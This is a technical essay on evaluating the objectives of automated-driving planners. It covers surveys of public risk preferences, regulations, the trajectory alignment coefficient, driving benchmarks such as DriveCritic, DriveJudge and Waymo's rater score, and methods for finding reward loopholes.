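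Participants approved of such cars but were reluctant to buy one. Their median stated likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 out of 100 if the government did not regulate these choices, and 21 if it required cars to sacrifice passengers to save more lives. Many people want others to drive cars that protect everyone but would rather own one that protects themselves. A manufacturer that follows its buyers' preferences will therefore tend to give too little weight to people outside the car.

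The Moral Machine, an online game whose results Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players chose who should die when a car's brakes failed. They strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The players were volunteers, and those who gave their details were mostly young, male and educated.

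Critics also object that the game presented deaths as certain and told players the victims' age, sex and social status, which a car would rarely know and arguably shouldn't use. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people choose to treat the potential victims equally, most did so. The original game lacked that option, which may explain some of the preferences in its results.

People seem to answer less selfishly when the risks are small. Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans everyday traffic situations in which an automated car's position affected everyone's risk. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, rather than simply choosing whatever avoided collisions for their own car. These situations resemble a planner's constant decisions more closely than a choice between deaths does. The results suggest that the conflict Bonnefon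 and colleagues found may be milder in ordinary driving, although the survey participants didn't actually have to take the risks they accepted.

### From an average answer to a legitimate weight

Geisslinger has tried to get weights for his formula from the public. Each of the nine questions in his Ethical Vehicle Experiment offered two ways to divide risk between two imaginary people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The total risk is 0.48 in both options, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about sharing risk (B) or preventing the worst injury (A). A program finds the weights that best fit all nine answers.

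The results cover 247 participants, excluding people who clicked through too quickly. On average, participants gave 53.5% of the weight to the lowest total, 34.7% to preventing the greatest harm and 11.7% to equality. The formula could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is good evidence that the three principles describe how these participants chose.

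The survey is weak evidence for what weights a car should use. About 80% of the participants were men, most were German, and many were in their twenties, partly because Geisslinger recruited through LinkedIn. The questions used probabilities in steps of 10%, while a driving risk may be a few in a million. The planner also raises harm to the power γ to bring the harm term into the same range as the others, but the scoring of the survey's example question did not. This changes what the weight means. With γ at 10, for example, the difference between harms of 0.4 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.2 to 0.006, so a weight of 34.7% from the survey gives much less protection against moderate injuries on the road.

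Averaging people's weights can also select a plan that most of them would reject. If only the total and equality count, plan B beats plan A when equality gets more than about 9% of the weight. If nine people give equality 5% and one gives it 80%, the average is 12.5%, so the car follows plan B although nine of the ten would choose plan A. Geisslinger's participants also differed widely, and he reports that no single set of weights dominated.

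A larger and more representative survey would solve the sampling problem, but it wouldn't settle whether a majority's preferences should decide how risk is divided. Cyclists are a minority in most places, and a majority of drivers could vote to put more risk on them. Some popular preferences, such as sparing people of higher status, should not be part of an objective at all. Geisslinger's design reduces self-interest by having participants judge as outside observers, but cyclists would still bear the risk those participants assign to them.

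If the public is not asked, someone at the manufacturer will choose the weights, which may be worse. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide how cars should resolve life-and-death dilemmas. This is a strong argument for public decisions, but a survey is only one input to them. A legislature can hear from the people who bear the risk, explain its reasons and rule out some preferences in advance. Surveys are most useful for showing where an objective departs from what people expect, so that its designers have to justify the difference.

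### What official bodies require

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving issued 20 rules in 2017. They put protecting people above preventing damage to property or harm to animals, and forbid any distinction by age, gender or physical condition in an unavoidable accident. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The rules exclude much of what Moral Machine players wanted, but do not clearly decide between plans A and B. Geisslinger reads them as allowing a benefit to one person to outweigh a risk to another.

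In 2020, the European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations, treating dilemmas as extreme cases of risk management and calling for shared ethical principles to guide how cars distribute risk. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group also wanted vulnerable road users to be protected to a similar level as other road users. This favours plan B, though the cyclist's risk of 7 is still well above the passenger's 4. The group did not say how large a difference is acceptable.

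Later rules made some of these principles binding. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving prohibits weighing lives by personal characteristics. The EU's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles do the same and add that protecting people outside the car must not be subordinate to protecting people inside. An objective that multiplies the passenger's risk by two and the cyclist's by one would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. A planner can also favour its passengers without unequal weights, for example if its objective omits an outcome that only cyclists care about, so an evaluator still has to compare the results for each group.

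### Everyday conflicts over a cyclist

Most conflicts on the road involve a few seconds of delay, a little discomfort and perhaps a traffic rule. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about such cases for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. The experts watched a video of an automated car behind a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The passenger has an important meeting, and the oncoming lane looks empty.

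The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. Several treated obeying the law as a moral baseline, while one would let the car depart from the speed limit if matching the surrounding traffic was safer. From the interviews, the researchers identified 13 kinds of reason that a car should respond to, including fairness, comfort and local customs. They recruited academics and industry specialists through their own networks and referrals, and did not set out to represent cyclists or any other group that bears the risk.

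*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns such reasons into functions that give a score from 0 to 1 to each of the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker who represents traffic rules. The driver's score falls once the car has followed the cyclist closely for 10 seconds. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new plan.

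In one simulated drive without this system, the car followed the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the system, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook through the oncoming lane and reached its goal 18 seconds after the start. At the official US values in the previous section, the 17 seconds saved would justify adding at most a 1-in-133-million chance of killing the cyclist. The researchers did not measure how much the risk rose. But they showed that staying behind, which EthicAR treats as the considerate choice, can also be unpleasant for a cyclist when the car is close.

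A companion paper scores alternative plans. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a trajectory's score is

S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores of the policymaker, driver and cyclist. The weights add up to 1. The balance term B is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when any of them is zero, and the researchers added it to discourage designers from ignoring anyone.

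They compared following the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and following scored lowest. The scoring functions help to explain this odd result for a method that weights the cyclist equally. With the 8-metre threshold from the supervision system, widening the gap from 1 to 1.5 metres raises the cyclist's score at the moment of passing by only 0.026. If the car is already a metre over the centre line, moving out another half metre lowers the policymaker's score by 0.078, so the total falls. The cyclist's function is steepest at 8 metres and flattens as the car gets closer, so it gives little weight to extra room at the close distances where the cyclist most needs it.

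The balance term cannot correct this. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and does not change their ranking. The paper also gives the term's value as 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but its formula gives 0.40. The term could help compare sets of weights before the car drives, but a minimum score that every chosen trajectory had to meet would better protect a neglected stakeholder.

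Both experiments also leave out oncoming drivers. The policymaker's score stands in for them, but it falls by the same amount whether the lane is empty or a car is approaching round a bend. The separate scores are still useful for identifying which stakeholder a decision disadvantages, and Suryana and colleagues show that small changes in the weights can abruptly switch the preferred trajectory. They acknowledge that the framework does not determine which weights are right, and that a single car and cyclist are far simpler than ordinary traffic.

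### Driving styles chosen by the occupant

Geisslinger and colleagues want users to have some choice over the weights, but they also think all road users should agree on them. These aims conflict whenever one person's choice affects another's risk. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an extreme version of this choice, an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how much their own lives counted relative to other people's.

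Tesla gave drivers a milder choice through the "Assertive" profile in its driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving Beta. In this profile, the car followed others more closely, changed lanes more often and could roll through stop signs. The rolling stop worked only below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), at junctions where every approach had a stop sign, and when the car detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to remove the function. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it.

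The function saved the driver a few seconds at each sign. The car used it only after detecting an empty junction, so much of the danger fell on people it failed to detect, who had no say in the setting. The recall removed one unlawful manoeuvre, but drivers could still choose between driving styles. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said it was seeking information from the company and that the human driver remained responsible. The driver's responsibility matters after a crash, but it doesn't mean that people in the next lane agreed to the risk.

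An evaluator should test each driving profile as a separate objective and report the results for people inside and outside the car. Suppose a faster profile saves the passenger a minute but raises the passenger's risk from 4 to 5 per million and a cyclist's from 7 to 10. The passenger can accept the first increase by choosing the profile, but three-quarters of the added risk falls on the cyclist. Manufacturers could still let passengers choose music, cabin temperature, route and gentler acceleration, and limit the faster profiles to settings that don't raise other people's risk above the default level.

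## Measuring how far an objective agrees with human judgements

A pair of drives can show that an objective is wrong if everyone ranks the pair one way and the objective ranks it the other. But most objectives rank some pairs correctly and others incorrectly, so an evaluator choosing between two versions needs to know how often each one agrees with people's rankings. That rate depends on which people the evaluator asks.

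### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a number for this, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person looks at pairs of drives and records which drive in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The evaluator then ranks the same pairs by the objective's score and counts:

- P, the pairs that the person and the objective rank the same way
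- Q, the pairs that they rank in opposite ways
- X₀, the pairs that only the objective ties
- Y₀, the pairs that only the person ties

The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The agreement score is 1 if the objective agrees with every preference and −1 if it reverses every one. An objective that ranks at random scores about 0. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a measure from 1945 for comparing rankings that contain ties.

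For example, suppose a cyclist ranks four ways in which a car could deal with a slow bicycle ahead, and the evaluator scores the same four drives with PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark score:

| Drive | Cyclist's rank | PDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes with 1.5 metres to spare | 1 | 1 |
| Stays behind, making half the possible progress | 2 | 0.792 |
| Overtakes with 30 centimetres to spare | 3 | 1 |
| Hits the cyclist | 4 | 0 |

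The four drives make six pairs, and PDMS orders four of the pairs as the cyclist does. It gives the two overtaking manoeuvres the same score, and it ranks the narrow one above staying behind, the reverse of the cyclist's order. The coefficient is (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) = 0.55.

The formula gives every pair the same weight, however serious the error. The objective in Muslimani and colleagues' driving example ranks a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked, as the toy objective does. It ranks the other five pairs correctly, so it still scores 0.67. An evaluator should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the coefficient.

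Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based reward shaping can also leave it unchanged. This shaping adds reward when the car reaches a more promising position and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so over a whole drive the changes cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where the drive started. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient is guaranteed to stay the same under such shaping only if both drives in each pair start from the same situation, or from the same mix of situations. Suppose the shaping adds one point for each kilometre closer to the destination. A drive that starts 12 km away then gains 12 extra points and one that starts 2 km away gains 2, which could reverse their order.

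### Agreement with whom

Suppose passengers judge ten pairs and pedestrians judge ten others. The objective agrees with the passengers on nine pairs and disagrees on one, so its coefficient for them is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. It agrees with the pedestrians on four and disagrees on six, which gives −0.2. Pooling all 20 pairs gives (13 − 7) / 20 = 0.3.

On these pairs, the objective agrees with passengers very often but with pedestrians less often than chance. The pooled figure obscures this difference by making the objective appear to suit everybody moderately well. The pooled figure also depends on whom the evaluator recruits. With 90 passenger pairs and 10 pedestrian pairs at the same rates of agreement, it rises to 0.7, although the objective and people's judgements are unchanged.

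### Two studies with reward designers

In two studies with 11 practitioners each, Muslimani and her colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Neither study involved road traffic.

In the 2025 study, participants chose between pairs of reward functions for a toy task in which an agent on a 4-by-4 grid looks for food and water. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and had to pick the reward function that fitted it. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. However, Muslimani and colleagues produced the "expert" ranking with a formula, the task's own score (the time the agent spent without hunger), and judged the trained agents by the same score. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people recover a known standard, which is easier than capturing what a person wants.

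The second study, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Participants tuned eight reward weights to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All 11 participants could see how their weights scored the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. The rewards from those six produced landings on the pad in 63% of test runs on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

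The difference was statistically significant, but it depends on very few people. The average of 0.20 among the five has a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never did. If one more participant's reward had worked as well as the first, the group's average would have doubled.

Tuning was still slow even with the coefficient, taking each participant an average of 44 adjustments. The researchers therefore built a smooth version of the formula that a training algorithm can maximise directly, and used it to learn rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They labelled 118 pairs of races from aggressive to timid, using signs such as collisions and overtaking attempts. The collision penalty was close to zero in the reward for aggressive driving and 2.4 in the reward for timid driving,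 compared with 0.5 in the game's default reward. Both rewards matched the labels. However, an objective that agrees with human preferences is only as good as those preferences, and someone who likes aggressive driving can get an objective that agrees with them but ignores the people they might hit.

### Distances between reward functions

Other researchers compare two reward functions directly, without asking anyone to rank drives. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, first removes differences that cannot affect the best policy, such as scale and potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a large set of possible steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

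EPIC can compare rewards on physically impossible steps, such as a car jumping sideways into the next street. DARD, from Wulfe and colleagues in 2022, uses a model of how the world moves to focus on steps that could happen. STARC, a family of distances from Skalse and colleagues, adds a guarantee that links the distance to the most a policy could lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct.

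Muslimani and colleagues point out that all of these distances must be measured from a correct reward to show whether an objective matches people's interests. Nobody has such a reward for driving. If the evaluator uses PDMS as the reference, a small distance shows only that the objective shares the flaws of PDMS. The distances are more useful for narrower tasks, such as checking how much a software update changed an objective or how closely a learned scorer reproduces the formula it imitates.

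### Driving scores against human choices

*The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), by Helou and colleagues, several of them from the robotaxi developer Motional, was the first large public test for driving. The researchers built 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and had multiple annotators choose between pairs of these. They then compared models trained on the annotators' choices with a rulebook, a ranked list of driving rules that they had written without looking at the data. The models and the rulebook used the same 14 rules. The trained models predicted the choices well, and the rulebook was only slightly less accurate while being easy to read. The choices also pointed to rules that the researchers had missed.

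More recent tests look for scenes where a benchmark score is likely to be wrong. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that the recorded human drivers in NAVSIM lose points under EPDMS, the extended version of PDMS. For example, EPDMS gives no lane-keeping credit to a car that is more than half a metre off-centre for over two seconds, even if it is steering around a stopped van. The researchers collected 5,730 pairs of paths in which the human driver had either left the lane centre or made little progress. Each pair compares the human's path with an alternative that has the opposite strengths or makes more progress.

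On the 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS ranked the preferred path higher only 41.4% of the time, which corresponds to a coefficient of −0.17 if there are no ties. Song and colleagues deliberately selected troublesome scenes, so this result does not estimate how often EPDMS is wrong in general. Guessing would have scored 50%, however, so the errors are systematic.

They also tested vision-language models, which take images and text, as judges. GPT-5, with no special training, agreed with the labels on 55.2% of pairs. DriveCritic, a smaller model that Song and colleagues trained for the task, agreed on 76.0%. A rule that always picked the human driver's path would have scored 78.2%, because that path was preferred in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. DriveCritic was not told which path was the human's, but its score still doesn't show that it can recognise when the other path was better. DriveCritic's verdict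 also changed on 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to select which of seven EPDMS rules apply to a scene. For example, the model can drop the lane-keeping rule if the car has to squeeze past roadworks. Ordinary code then calculates the score from the rules that apply.

Annotators watched recorded human driving that had scored badly on the rules and judged whether it was reasonable in the circumstances, producing 33,577 labelled two-second windows for training and testing. On a test set of 1,083 windows, the researchers measured how often a randomly chosen reasonable window scored higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. The figure was 58% for EPDMS, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 79% for DriveJudge. It was 49% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. At one cut-off, GPT-5.4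 classified about 77% of the windows correctly, but calling every window reasonable would have done as well, since 76.7% of them were.

These averages don't show that DriveJudge can ignore collisions. Its training labels mark any rule, including the collision rule, as irrelevant whenever annotators accepted a drive that the rule scored low. The instructions tell the model that collisions always matter, but if the model drops the collision rule anyway, the formula treats the plan as collision-free. An evaluator who uses such a judge should run the collision check separately, so that the judge can't turn it off.

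### Who labelled the pairs

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the DriveCritic pairs, which they describe as annotated by GPT-4 and verified by humans. Song and colleagues report instead that their paper's main author labelled the whole test set alone. For the training set, they assumed that the human path was better in pairs that trade lane keeping against progress, and used GPT-5 to label pairs that differ only in progress. Their account is the better evidence because it is more detailed and comes from the people who did the work. Two researchers are authors of both papers, and the later description by Sun and colleagues may mix up the training and test sets.

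The correction matters because every accuracy figure on these test pairs measures agreement with one specialist in automated driving. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a second person would have made the same choices.

There is some indirect evidence that a second person would not judge all the pairs as the main author did. The main author had already discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, but Sun and colleagues found more ambiguous cases among the rest and removed 304, over a quarter of the test set. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after this removal.

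| Method | All 1,166 pairs | 862 pairs after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Always the human driver's path | 78.2 | 70.5 |
| EPDMS | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| DriveCritic | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | – | 82.8 |

In the first row, the human path was the better one in 912 pairs before the removal and 608 after it. That is a drop of exactly 304, so the annotator had preferred the human's path in every removed pair. There were also 304 progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the human's path, and the human was the slower driver in all of them. If these are the same pairs, the cleaned test has no progress-only pairs left in which the slower path was the right answer.

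Sun and colleagues reasonably justify the removal by saying that a car creeping forward and a car standing still can be equally acceptable. But removing such cases only when the label favours the slower car would bias the test towards progress, and would explain why EPDMS improved by 15 points without any change to its formula. DriveJudge still beats every other method on the remaining pairs, but testing whether it recognises justified caution would require a different test set.

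### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

The robotaxi company Waymo built human ratings into its benchmark *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which has 4,021 driving segments of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each segment, trained raters picked three possible five-second paths and scored them from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide.

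These deductions set how much each fault counts relative to the others. An unsafe moment loses as many points as a needless braking and a hesitation combined. Taken literally, the rubric would give a score of 8 to a path whose only fault is a collision, which is above the 6 that the researchers treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A real collision will usually involve other faults too, but it is up to the rater to lower the score enough.

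The *Rater Feedback Score* compares a planner's path with the three rated ones at three and five seconds. Around each rated path is a zone of tolerance. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more, the zone extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and back at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds it shrinks to as little as half that size. A planner whose path stays inside the zone receives the rated path's full score. Outside it, the score is

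rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated path, in multiples of the tolerance, in whichever direction is worse. The benchmark takes the best result among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose raters gave 10 to a path that passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare after three seconds. A plan that runs 0.9 metres closer at that moment, and is back within tolerance by five seconds, also scores 10, though it leaves the cyclist only 0.6 metres. The score also has a floor of 4, so it cannot distinguish a plan that matches a path rated 1 from a plan that matches one rated 4.

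Xu and colleagues support the score by showing that it rises from 7.14 to 7.39 as they give a planner relevant training data, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. This is mild evidence, because it shows that the score agrees with what engineers expect to help. A direct test would be to show people new plans and check whether the score predicts their choices. The differences between planners are also small. The methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail range from 7.54 to 7.99, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, report 8.05. This total range of about half a point is a quarter of the deduction for one safety fault. Some developers already train on the score, which rewards planners for exploiting its gaps.

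### Judging what happened or judging the decision

A person comparing two drives might judge which had the better outcome or which was driven better. An objective's score for a finished drive measures only the outcome.

Most methods that learn rewards from preferences assume that people compare totals. In the standard model, which Muslimani and colleagues also describe, the probability that somebody prefers drive 1 to drive 2 is

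1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the summed rewards. With totals of 10 and 8, the person picks the first drive 88% of the time. Researchers call this the *partial return* model, because the sum covers only the clip that the person sees.

The alternative is *regret*, which measures how much reward a driver's choices lost compared with the best possible choices. If outcomes don't depend on chance, the regret of a clip is the best total available from its start, minus the sum of the reward collected during the clip and the best total still available from its end. Suppose two cars are approaching the same turning, and each could collect at most 30 more points. Car A speeds ahead for 4 points but misses the turning, after which it can collect at most 20. Car B slows down and gets into the correct lane, which earns 2 points and leaves 28 available. Partial return favours A by 4 points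 to 2, but regret favours B, because B's regret is 0 and A's is 6. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, collected people's choices in a simple simulated delivery task and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did.

The distinction matters even more when luck is involved. Suppose overtaking on a blind bend gains 1 point for the time saved but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash, which loses 75,000 points. Overtaking has an expected value of about −74 points, so a car that maximises this objective would wait. If the test clip shows an overtake in which nobody happened to be coming, that clip scores 1 point more than waiting. A rater who judges the decision will still prefer the car that waited. The coefficient then counts this as a disagreement, even though the rater prefers the same action that maximises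 the expected score.

Hindsight makes human ratings agree better with an outcome score, but it also makes them a worse guide to how the car should have driven with the information it had at the time. Waymo's raters could see what other road users did next in the recording. A path that passes close to a child on the kerb looks harmless once the rater knows that the child stood still.

The same cause could explain some of the poor agreement in the DriveJudge study. The annotators judged whether the driving followed reasonable practice, which is a question about decisions, while EPDMS scores the outcome of a four-second plan in recorded traffic.

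Muslimani and colleagues define the coefficient so that each side of a pair can be a distribution of possible drives. The evaluator can therefore describe a manoeuvre with its range of outcomes and compare people's choice with the objective's expected score. People handle very small probabilities badly, so this works best for risks they can picture. For single clips, the evaluator should stop the recording at the moment of decision and ask which action was better, then show the rest and ask which result was better. The evaluator should compare the second answer with the score of the finished drive.

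### Choosing the scenes

Nearly any objective will look good on a random sample of traffic, because most scenes are easy, but the same objective can look worse than guessing on scenes chosen for difficulty. EPDMS and DriveJudge often disagree about hard pairs, but when Sun and colleagues scored eight planners on NAVSIM with both, the two measures put 27 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order, a Kendall rank correlation of 0.93.

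An evaluator should test the objective on both ordinary and hard scenes and report agreement for each separately. If a combined figure is necessary, the weights should reflect how often each kind of scene occurs. Suppose an objective agrees with people on 95% of comparisons in ordinary scenes and 41% in hard ones, and one scene in 20 is hard. Its overall agreement is about 92%. But injuries may be concentrated in the hard scenes, so the evaluator should never report the overall figure alone.

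The drives should differ in ways that people care about. Muslimani and colleagues generated their trajectories with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid task, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200, but far more can go wrong on a city street than on a 4-by-4 grid. For driving, the evaluator can combine recorded human drives, output from several planners and deliberately flawed versions of both. The sample should also include the drives that score highest under the objective, since training will produce drives like these.

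### Choosing the viewpoint

The tests so far rely mostly on trained observers who see camera images and an overhead map. These observers can judge distances and right of way, but they can't feel the car brake or experience its approach from the kerb. Song and colleagues left one comfort term out of their analysis because comfort is hard to judge by eye. Waymo's five criteria cover safety, law and efficiency, but not whether the car frightened a pedestrian or kept one waiting.

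Passengers should judge rides they have taken, or at least felt in a moving simulator. For pedestrians, the evaluator can film or render the same encounter from eye height at the crossing, including versions from the eye height of a child or a wheelchair user. Cyclists need to see and hear the car coming from behind. The evaluator should tell raters whose interests they are judging, because raters who drive may answer "which drive is better?" from a driver's point of view.

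### How many pairs

Ten pairs per group, as in the earlier example, are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval for the passengers' coefficient of 0.8 runs from about 0.19 to 0.96. For the pedestrians' coefficient of −0.2, it runs from −0.66 to 0.37, so the objective might serve them tolerably well. If the objective agreed with human judgements on 40 of 100 pedestrian pairs, the coefficient would still be −0.2, but the interval would narrow to between −0.38 and just under 0, which is barely enough to conclude that the objective does worse than chance.

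As a rule of thumb, when there are no ties, about 100 independent pairs are enough to estimate a coefficient to within 0.2, and about 400 to within 0.1. Each group needs that many pairs, because even a large sample of passengers' judgements doesn't measure how far the objective agrees with pedestrians' judgements.

Pairs are rarely independent, however. One person who ranks 12 drives produces 66 pairs, all of which reflect the same tastes. Suppose 16 raters judge 25 pairs each, and each rater's answers correlate at 0.1. The 400 pairs then give about as much information as 118 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 0.1 to 0.18. With 200 raters judging two pairs each, it would stay near 0.1. It is therefore better to use more raters and give each one fewer pairs, and to calculate the interval by resampling whole raters and whole scenes.

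Several people should also judge some of the same pairs, because the agreement between raters limits how high an objective can score. If 80% of raters choose the same drive in every pair, no objective can agree with more than 80% of the answers, so the highest possible coefficient is 0.6. An objective that scores 0.55 is then close to the best possible, but the same score would be poor on pairs where raters are almost unanimous.

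### When groups disagree

When two groups of raters disagree, the evaluator should first check whether the disagreement is real. Raters may have misread the scene, or one group may have judged the driving decision and the other its result. If the difference persists with clearer instructions and a larger sample, averaging the ratings would hide the information the test was meant to provide.

Reward learning can do this averaging without anyone noticing. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their smooth version of the coefficient leads to the same reward even when some of the labels are wrong. This is useful if the minority labels are mistakes. But suppose 70% of the labels for a close pass come from passengers who like it and 30% from cyclists who don't. The method cannot distinguish the cyclists' answers from mistakes, so it learns only the passengers' preference.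 Muslimani and colleagues leave reconciling several experts to future work.

A report on an objective should therefore give each group's coefficient with its interval, lowest first. It should also list the pairs that all groups rank the same way but the objective ranks differently, because nobody benefits from those errors. For pairs on which the groups disagree, it should show how often the objective's ranking matches each group's.

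## Finding harmful behaviour that the objective rewards by mistake

An objective's scores can match people's ratings on every drive they have rated, and a training algorithm may still find a way of driving that scores well but that nobody wants. The ratings can't be used to predict this, because no car had driven that way when people gave them. An evaluator therefore has to search for loopholes deliberately. The evaluator first separates the terms in the formula that measure outcomes from those that only encourage a habit, then removes bad behaviour from recorded drives and rescores them, and traces how the scoring software turns a plan into a number. The last steps, which take the most resources, are to optimise the objective harder and harder and to repeat the tests with different simulation software.

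### Separating outcomes from hints

Rewarding a policy for staying in one lane is reward shaping, because staying in one lane is a hint about how to achieve the outcome of arriving unhurt. To tell whether a term in the objective measures an outcome or a hint, the evaluator can ask whether anyone would mind if the term's value changed while everything that happened to people stayed the same. If nobody would mind, the term is a hint.

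In their survey of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought another two arguably did. Some reward functions favoured staying near the lane centre, overtaking or steering straight. One penalised lane changes. That penalty makes sense on an empty road, but it also applies when a car moves over to keep away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver. The researchers examined eight of the 13 papers in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

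Outcomes that people care about can conflict too. A fuel penalty discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. If the weights are right, the crash counts for far more than the fuel, so the car accelerates. But when a car gives up safety to collect a shaping reward, nobody benefits, because that reward is only there to help the policy learn.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

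Designers use hints because learning from outcomes alone is slow. A car that has never reached its destination has no experience of the reward for arriving. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, adds hints safely. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for how promising each situation is, and adds this to the reward at every step:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

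Here s is the situation before the step and s′ the situation after it. The discount factor γ is 1 if later rewards count in full. In that case, the extra reward over a drive of T steps is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all situations between the first and the last cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the car has no influence over where it starts. All policies that start there gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change. With γ below 1, the discounted terms cancel in the same way.

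Suppose the true reward is 10 for arriving at a destination 10 km away, −4 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, and Φ is the number of kilometres by which the car has got closer. A car that crashes halfway collects 5 points of shaping reward on the way and loses them when the drive ends, so it still scores −4. A car that circles the block loses as many points driving away from the destination as it gains driving towards it. But if the designer forgets the deduction at the end, the crash scores 5 − 4 = 1, which is more than the 0 for staying parked. An evaluator should therefore check what happens to the shaping reward when a drive ends, especially in a collision.

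If a shaping term does not have this form, the evaluator can score the same set of drives with and without it. Any two drives that swap places in the ranking show how the term has changed the objective.

### Editing out the bad behaviour

When a trained car does something undesirable, its designers often can't tell whether the reward encouraged the behaviour or training simply failed. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the recorded drive as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then scoring both versions with the reward. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

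Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every 100 metres and subtracts 2 for each lane change. A car stays in the nearest lane as it passes a driver changing a tyre on the hard shoulder. The evaluator edits a copy of the drive so that the car moves over one lane for the pass and then returns, without changing speed. Almost anyone would prefer the edited drive, but its two extra lane changes lower its score by 4 points, so the reward favours passing close to the driver.

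If the score had risen instead, the objective would already reward the better drive, and the problem would be in the training. If it had stayed the same, the objective would score both drives equally, and training could produce either one. The edit has to be small because a car that also slowed down would lose points for progress, and the evaluator couldn't tell which change had lowered the score.

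This test needs an example of bad behaviour to start from, and the obvious road scenes may not reveal one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an automated search for scenes that reveal flaws in a reward. In simulated design sessions, the search helped more than choosing scenes at random or by difficulty. In one useful scene, the reward led the automated car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, which an evaluator testing only busy junctions would have missed.

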